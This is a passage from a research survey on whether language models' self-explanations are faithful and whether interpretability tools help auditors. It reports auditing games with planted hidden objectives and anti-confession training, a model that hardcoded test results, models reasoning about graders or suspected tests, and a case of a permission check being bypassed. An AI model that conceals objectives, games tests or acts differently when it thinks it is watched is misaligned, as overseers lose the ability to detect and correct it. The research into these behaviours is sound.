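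The researchers also copied internal activity between paired questions. In each pair, removing the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not the other. Copies that affected the answer more also tended to affect the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model whose behaviour they had let change during training, and that model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

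Together, these results make it likely that a model can learn to use its own answering process to predict its own simple answers. This access is useful but narrow. The results don't show that a model can report why it wrote a long response or took an unexpected action, because answering a question again doesn't reveal what produced the answer.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

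If ordinary training rewards convincing explanations, developers could instead reward accurate ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this with hints, which they call cues. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model reads the first chain of thought and predicts the answer without the cue.
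3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that misled the second model less likely.

The score has to penalise models that blame a cue that had no effect, so Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

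Recall is the share of influential cues that the second model detects from the reasoning. On a set of logic problems, training raised gpt-oss-120b's recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. These rates give a G-mean of at least √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 0.92. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested the answer was no. The trained model wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its answer to agree with the user.

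Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of about 35 points on cues. Simply asking for faithful reasoning helped much less. The improvement extended to new cues, such as hints from a different source, and to new sets of questions. But for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

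They also trained models on more general counterfactuals, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least". Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with general counterfactuals, and vice versa.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models with reinforcement learning. They inserted either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief about the answer, into prompts. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not. They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation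 mentioned it. A model that mentioned 75% of the insertions that changed its answer and 22% of those that did not would score about 0.53.

With random words, the correlation rose to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models became much better at recognising influential words but still left them out of their explanations.

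Models that learned from one kind of insertion improved little on the other. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from opinions to random words.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The paper reports the same scores for opinions (0.664 and 0.607) under both training methods, so at least one pair may be a mistake. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether the final evaluation used the models' decisions from before or after training. If the evaluation used the earlier decisions, some explanations may have been faithful to choices the trained model would no longer make.

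The results of Guo and colleagues are more encouraging, because their models' explanations still matched their behaviour as it changed. In one experiment, they trained a model to explain its answers to ordinary questions that contained hints, and also taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. The model then correctly explained how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. But the nonsense questions had the same format as the ordinary ones, and each model in the study learned only one kind of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues report wider transfer from more varied training examples.

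Training a model on a test also makes the test less useful as a check. A developer who has trained a model to admit to planted hints can no longer treat such admissions as evidence that its other explanations are faithful. To get that evidence, the developer would need to test the model with a kind of influence absent from the training, such as a note arguing against the correct answer.

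## Whether interpretability tools help an analyst find the cause

Several tools now turn a language model's internal activity into readable text. Explanations based on these tools seem better founded than those based only on the transcript, because they appear to come from inside the model. To test whether they are better, researchers compare two analysts who read the same transcript and answer the same question about the model's behaviour, only one of whom has the tool. The difference between their scores is the tool's uplift. If the analyst with the tool is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the other in 79, the tool added almost nothing, even if its output looked revealing.

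This comparison works only where the researchers know the right answer. They can train a model to have a hidden objective and ask analysts to find it, or they can establish by experiment what causes a behaviour they did not plant. The tools have looked much more useful for finding planted objectives than for explaining natural behaviour.

### Three tools that read a network's activity

Sparse autoencoders, discussed earlier, give the analyst a list of active features with a short description of each. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The analyst picks part of the transcript and asks a question, such as what the model predicts the user will do next.

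A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a description without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activity h from one position in the text and writes a few lines about it. The reconstructor sees only those lines and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activity. Training brings the estimate closer to the original, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

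FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activity over many texts. If the activity's average squared distance is 1 from h̄ and 0.3 from the reconstruction, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are in ordinary English because the verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style. An NLA also invents some details. For example, it may describe a text about a historical dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions.

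### Finding an objective that someone planted

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model exploited biases in the reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and concealed this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The auditing techniques included sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI auditors investigate the same model. Auditors with an NLA did better than those without one, and could succeed without seeing the data that had given the model its objective.

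People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

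The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it also had an extra tool. It made ten guesses after each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
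| User sampling, with another model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without that help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques don't look inside the network. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of its answer. None of them helped when the investigator had to devise the inputs itself, partly because it often didn't use the technique it was given. For example, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

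Tools that read or alter the network's activity helped with only some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered success by 11 points on these models, and the other four averaged about 51%. The tools gave almost no benefit on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average.

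One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion. But the investigator sometimes failed to follow up on a useful clue. When a model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

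Steering towards honesty did harm because it produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator then followed. The scoring hides part of this problem because an investigator gets full marks for one good guess among ten, even if it can't tell which one is good. A developer would have to decide which guess to believe. The blind audits described earlier, of an ordinary Llama model, often reported a hidden goal that nobody had planted.

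### Finding the cause of something a model does anyway

Karvonen and colleagues built a test around behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
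3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times and another model counts the answers that show the behaviour.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10 enter the test.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original script. One of the edits the investigator tried was renaming the parameters a and b, after which Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

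| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the arithmetic | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma's errors depend mainly on the two names appearing together, since changing either one removes most of them. Using names with a similar meaning, upper and lower, preserves many of the errors. In the report, the investigator is less careful about the last row, taking the result to refute the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as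 correct answers.

They turn the effects into claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. The request to look for bugs produced a 44-point change, so it would not qualify. False claims are hard to reject by common sense, because each describes an edit the investigator thought worth trying. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, effects that a second agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

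The pipeline can also reveal causes that a model's written reasoning omits. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

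### What the tools added to the transcript

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could also make up to five queries about Gemma's activity. Karvonen and colleagues measured its estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the test with two other predictors.

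| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's performance, and Gemini did much worse with an NLA. When the researchers varied the number of queries and the amount of activity each query covered, the tools changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. The researchers also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but it found no changes that helped.

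The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was an improvement, because adding the requirement didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

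In another case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch and used the name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default setting was irrelevant and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma associated with the name, but that association was not why Gemma used it.

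The NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy changed little.

Karvonen and colleagues then examined the NLA's output for 479 true claims. Both the factor that the edit changed and the behaviour almost always appeared in the output, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 3 claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions for every position in the transcript, instead of only the positions the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were more common and appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But combining them with the transcript-based estimates improved AUROC by only 0.001, so the predictor had apparently already found much the same clues in the transcript.

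Uplift also depends on how much the analyst can work out unaided. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activity than when it read the texts. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the texts. An NLA can therefore help a weak reader while helping a strong one little. This might explain part of the null result, though the predictors in Karvonen's test still had room to improve.

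### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training does not reward an NLA for describing causes correctly. A description scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activity from it. For that, the description has to identify the state, but it can be wrong about what the state does.

A hypothetical description of a model's internal state has two parts: the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the state from the description, may need only the words. If so, deleting the part about bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing that part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only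 if the new wording changed the reconstruction. Intervening on the state could distinguish the true account from the false one, because the two accounts imply different effects on the model's output.

One objection is that editing a description can change what a model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet after a line ending in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the word identifies a state, but that the evidence of what the state does comes from the steering experiment. This seems right, and it also means that an analyst can test a description by turning it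 into an intervention, though each claim needs a separate experiment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, though the trend was noisy. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, not the model's own processing, which an explanation of behaviour would have to describe correctly.

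The argument applies only to NLAs, so it can't explain why activation oracles, which learn from questions with known answers, also gave no uplift. Another possible explanation is that the activity contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Bazzani and Mossing's results are consistent with this. They showed 30 questions to Qwen3-8B, each with a black square beside the correct option, and then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had misled the model. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA's description of the activity at that square whether Qwen had been misled. They also gave the NLA activity from more layers and earlier positions, and briefly penalised false claims. It then did better on most of their tests but not on this one,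 which depends on what Qwen would have answered without the square rather than on what the text contains.

CHIVE's self-prediction results also suggest that access to a network's internals adds little. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. On the full, unfiltered set of claims, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. Another model trained on the same records did just as well on claims about Qwen3-8B, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the model tends to behave.

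Some of this learning carried over to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that its verdict on a moral question had depended on the user's stated opinion. Afterwards, it correctly identified 82% of the verdicts that had, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. The larger model identified only 11%, with no false alarms. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues measured a positive Normalized Simulatability Gain for every model they tested, but they used much more structured questions.

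### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

Planting a behaviour can leave traces that natural behaviour lacks. In some auditing games, the model has learned to give clues about a secret word without revealing it. An auditor can list the concepts active where the model's reply begins and look for one that is not in the prompt. This method would not find the cause of Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because that cause, the parameter names, is in the prompt. A tool that reports those names does not distinguish them from everything else there.

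The way a behaviour is planted also makes a large difference. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models by several methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then trained more models to imitate these models' answers. An AI investigator looked for the quirks by using activation oracles on unrelated prompts.

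| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy of the audit |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into the model's ordinary training data | 10.8% |
| Imitation of any directly trained model | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a model that learned from a separate set of preferred and rejected answers | 6.0% |

The quirks were hardest to find when models acquired them in a more natural way. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data for quirks has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the network. A model that only imitates another model's answers would not inherit that mark. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Retraining one family of models with the data in a different order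 changed little, so chance probably doesn't explain the large gaps.

These models have only about a billion parameters, and hidden motives in a large model might look different. But the audits had an advantage that real ones often lack. The oracle could compare the altered model's activity with the original's, while a developer investigating a natural behaviour may have no version of the model without it. In AuditBench, which uses much larger models, success also depended strongly on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A tool's success with one kind of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will work on natural behaviour.

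### Hypotheses that someone might have guessed anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, which the analyst then tests by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

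Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the tool had been necessary. They wrote descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA paper, leaving out the causes. They then gave the descriptions to two models whose training data ended before the paper appeared, and asked for their five best hypotheses. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three hypotheses.

| Behaviour | Cause identified with the NLA | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
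|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data with untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and gives the right one | It had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had planned the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | It had memorised the wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

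This check holds a tool to Nisbett and Wilson's standard that an explanation should be better than an outsider's guess. The check has weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have hinted at them unintentionally. The models may also have read about rhyme planning, which Anthropic researchers had first reported in an earlier model. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the NLA found causes nobody would have considered.

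An analyst must also choose among plausible guesses, because a list that includes the right cause also includes several wrong ones. The NLA's descriptions did point the researchers towards the faulty data, but CHIVE tested this ability to choose over many more cases and found no benefit. The tools may be better suited to scanning large numbers of transcripts for something odd. Bazzani and Mossing report one such use. While Claude Opus 4.8 was still in training, NLAs helped researchers spot transcripts in which it seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one.

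### When nobody can run the experiment

CHIVE's predictors could read Gemma's activity but not change it. Activation patching or steering would have let a predictor come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The restriction makes the test fair, but it also limits the null result to tools used to read activity.

A second limitation, which is harder to avoid, is that Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools in cases where an analyst wouldn't need them. They found the right answers by editing the prompt and counting the responses, which an analyst could also do. In the comments on their post about the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that the tools are most promising where such experiments are impractical. For example, an analyst might want to know whether a model refrained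 from killing someone in a simulated scenario because it suspected a test. The direct approach is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which an AI could kill a person. Another example is an answer with a flaw that is too subtle for people to notice but that the model recognises.

The post also notes that Anthropic's published safety assessments often use these tools to say what a model believed, for instance that it regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought otherwise, which is a counterfactual claim. Most of the assessments' case studies don't report what an analyst could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed. The researchers, most of whom work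 at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output are only "suggestive evidence".

Šekrst and Geld argue that analysts can easily treat a tool's output as a hypothesis and check it by other means when the behaviour is ordinary, but that the tools are meant for cases in which no such check exists. The main example is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mention this suspicion more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after someone has made a test more realistic. Something in the network therefore tracks the difference, but it could be either a belief about being tested or a response to artificial-looking text, since both would vary in the same way.

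Højmark's method of changing a model's beliefs through further training might help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of prompt comes from a test, and another to believe that it comes from real users. Both copies would then read the same prompt, so the style of the text couldn't explain a difference in the NLA's descriptions. However, beliefs planted this way, like the quirks in the auditing games, may be easier to read than the ones a model forms by itself.

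## Whether people predict a policy better after reading explanations

In the tests of interpretability tools, another AI model usually read the explanations. Researchers who study game-playing agents more often write for people, many of whom know nothing about machine learning. They can test an explanation by checking whether it helps these readers answer questions about the agent.

### What a fair test needs

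Researchers must ask people questions with known answers. They can stop a recording just before the agent moves and ask what it will do next. They can train several agents on different rewards and ask which reward one of them was trained on. Or they can show two agents and ask which one plays better.

A control group should answer the same questions without an explanation, because people who know a game can often predict a competent player's moves. Comparing scores only with random guessing mistakes what readers already knew for an effect of the explanation. A study that only compares two explanations can show which one works better, but that one may still be no more useful than no explanation.

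Researchers should also record readers' confidence separately from their accuracy. Suppose two people each predict 6 out of 10 moves correctly. One is confident only about those six, while the other is confident about all ten. Their accuracy is the same, but the second person will act on four wrong predictions without checking them.

Many explanation methods are never tested for whether they help people predict a policy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study.

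### Explanations that only need to sound human

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed that a machine could explain each action as if a person had performed it. They reasoned that people often can't report what caused their own behaviour, yet listeners still learn something from the reasons they give. They designed their method, which they called AI rationalisation, to produce plausible post-hoc narration, and stated that its output need not reflect how the agent actually decided.

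Researchers asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They used 225 of these comments to write rules for which kind of sentence suits which situation, then used the rules to generate training examples for a translation network. The network received the state of the game before a move, the move, and the state afterwards, and produced a sentence. In new situations, its sentence matched the appropriate rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 20% for always choosing the most common rule.

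This accuracy measures agreement with rules from human players. The input contains nothing from inside the agent, so two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence.

The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch food. Three robots made identical moves, but one gave rationalisations, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationalisations, and one participant wrote that its comments had let them get into the robot's mind.

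A later, larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), collected more than 2,000 spoken comments from 60 Frogger players and trained two versions of the network. The focused version received only a 7-by-7 area around the frog, while the complete version received the whole board. In the first experiment, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: a random one from the players' comments, one from the network, and the best human one. They rated each rationale on four scales, including whether it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's rationales scored well above the random ones but below the best human ones.

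These ratings can't show insight into a learned policy, because human players made all five moves. Some participants judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reason, which favors rationales that match common sense. A rationale can also easily outscore a random one just by fitting the scene, without identifying what caused the move, because a random one may mention something that isn't on the screen.

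A second experiment shows how much explanations can change people's impression of the same behaviour. The two versions of the network explained the same moves and differed only in their view of the board. Of the 65 people who compared them, 48 said the complete version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the focused version. Participants described the agent with the complete rationales as planning ahead and the other as thinking only about its next step. The researchers had also found that a Q-learning agent can learn to play Frogger well from a limited view, so a complete rationale could cite a truck that was outside such an agent's view.

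People readily come up with reasons of this kind without being given an explanation. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots at three stages of training. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed medicine across a table. Observers' estimates of how much each robot had learned followed its actual progress, including when one overtook the other. They also described the robots as having goals, remembering obstacles and planning routes. In earlier interviews with nine people, one thought an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward did not include safety.

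Some of these descriptions may be reasonable summaries of behaviour, and one observer correctly suggested that an agent was mapping actions to states. The researchers did not score the answers, and they asked questions that encouraged people to name goals, such as what goals the robot had. The study therefore shows which explanations come easily to people, but not how often those explanations are wrong.

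### Predicting the next move

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested object saliency maps on 40 people. Participants watched clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that ended just before it chose a direction. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the maps for the same three moments. Over ten clips, the group with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots predicted 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

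The maps replaced the screenshots, so the group that saw them had less information about walls and about what each object was. The comparison was therefore not quite between having an explanation and having none. The maps may have helped just enough to make up for the lost information. A group that saw both would have shown whether the maps add anything.

The maps' effect also varied between clips, and the overall variation was statistically significant (p = 0.005). In one clip, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots, which the maps marked as important. Among people with screenshots, 75% predicted that it would turn towards the cherry, but 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that it would continue down. People with screenshots did better on another clip. The evidence for any single clip is weaker. The smallest of the three notable p-values was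 0.007, which would not pass a strict correction for ten tests.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, with 124 people who had never studied AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four objects at each decision. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and its score.

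Reward bars rely on splitting the agent's reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The agent learns a separate estimate Q_c for each type c, and chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The following invented numbers show how a reader would use the bars.

| Expected future reward | Attack fort A | Attack fort B |
|---|---|---|
| From damage to enemies | 80 | 60 |
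| From damage to friends | −40 | −5 |
| Total | 40 | 55 |

The agent attacks fort B, and the bars show that it would have chosen fort A if it had ignored damage to friends. The bars are faithful to this final step because the agent adds these numbers and compares the totals. They don't show why the network predicts that attacking fort A would harm friends.

Participants predicted the agent's choice in each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. Everyone outside the control group also saw an explanation at that point. An explanation could therefore improve their predictions only if it taught them something that applied to later decisions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

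Only people who had seen both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. The bars also showed a fault that was hard to infer from the agent's moves. The agent predicted penalties for attacking friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. The eight people who noticed this excessive caution had all seen the bars.

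No group's predictions became more accurate as the session went on, and which explanation worked best varied from one decision to the next. At three decisions, people who saw both maps and bars did worst and the control group did best. One of the better-informed participants tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. A member of the control group picked the enemy with the least health and was right.

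At four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. When the agent made counterintuitive choices, such as attacking a distant fort while a tank threatened a friend, every group did no better than guessing. People with both kinds of explanation also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined. The extra information improved their general account of the agent but sometimes made that account harder to apply.

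Causal explanations have a better record on prediction. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied agents that play StarCraft II, a war game in which players construct buildings and train soldiers. They drew a graph showing which quantities affect which others, and through which actions. For example, supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, which affects how many enemies the player destroys. A program then estimated the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

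The program explains why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks by following the arrows from each action to the rewards and reporting where the two cases differ. The agent has one supply depot, and barracks would be the better choice only if it had three. The program's explanation is that the agent's goal is to have more depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

In a study with 120 people, these explanations helped participants predict the agent's actions better than two baseline explanations did, though they did not significantly increase trust. Participants learned something useful, but much of it may have been about the game rather than the agent, because the graph describes how actions affect the environment and the researchers supplied its structure. Anyone who learns what barracks are for will predict any sensible player better, regardless of what that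 player's network responds to.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began by having 30 people watch agents play and write 240 explanations. These mostly referred to a later action that the current one would make possible, as when someone builds barracks in order to train soldiers. The researchers therefore added a prediction of the agent's later action to their explanations. They also used decision trees to represent the policy. In a test with 90 people and three tasks, the new explanations again did better than two baselines. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the more natural form and how much from the better model of the policy.

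### Recognising what an agent was trained to do

An agent's next move can be easy to predict even when its aim is unclear. A Ms. Pac-Man agent that moves away from a ghost may be trying to stay alive or to eat more dots. Some researchers therefore ask about the reward behind the behaviour.

Towers and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this kind, both from 2023. Septon and colleagues trained agents on rewards that ranged from sensible to irrational, and asked people which of two agents was better. They tested combinations of explanations for single decisions and summaries of the whole policy. Huber and colleagues tested the counterfactual images from GANterfactual-RL. They trained agents to value dots, pills and ghosts to different degrees, then asked people to pick the two things that mattered most to each agent.

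Towers and colleagues report that people in both studies answered poorly despite feeling confident. Errors in the explanations may have contributed in the second study. Many of the generated images failed to produce the intended action, and even a careful reader could draw the wrong conclusion from those images.

Towers and colleagues ran the most direct test themselves. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with its own reward.

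| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each ghost eaten |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

One hundred people recruited online each saw four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during its training. The second used words and a chart to forecast the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence describing its next action, and the fourth was a saliency map. Participants answered four questions for each kind, giving 400 answers per kind. For each question, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In the table, answers count as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

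| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were confident | Accuracy of confident answers | Stated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
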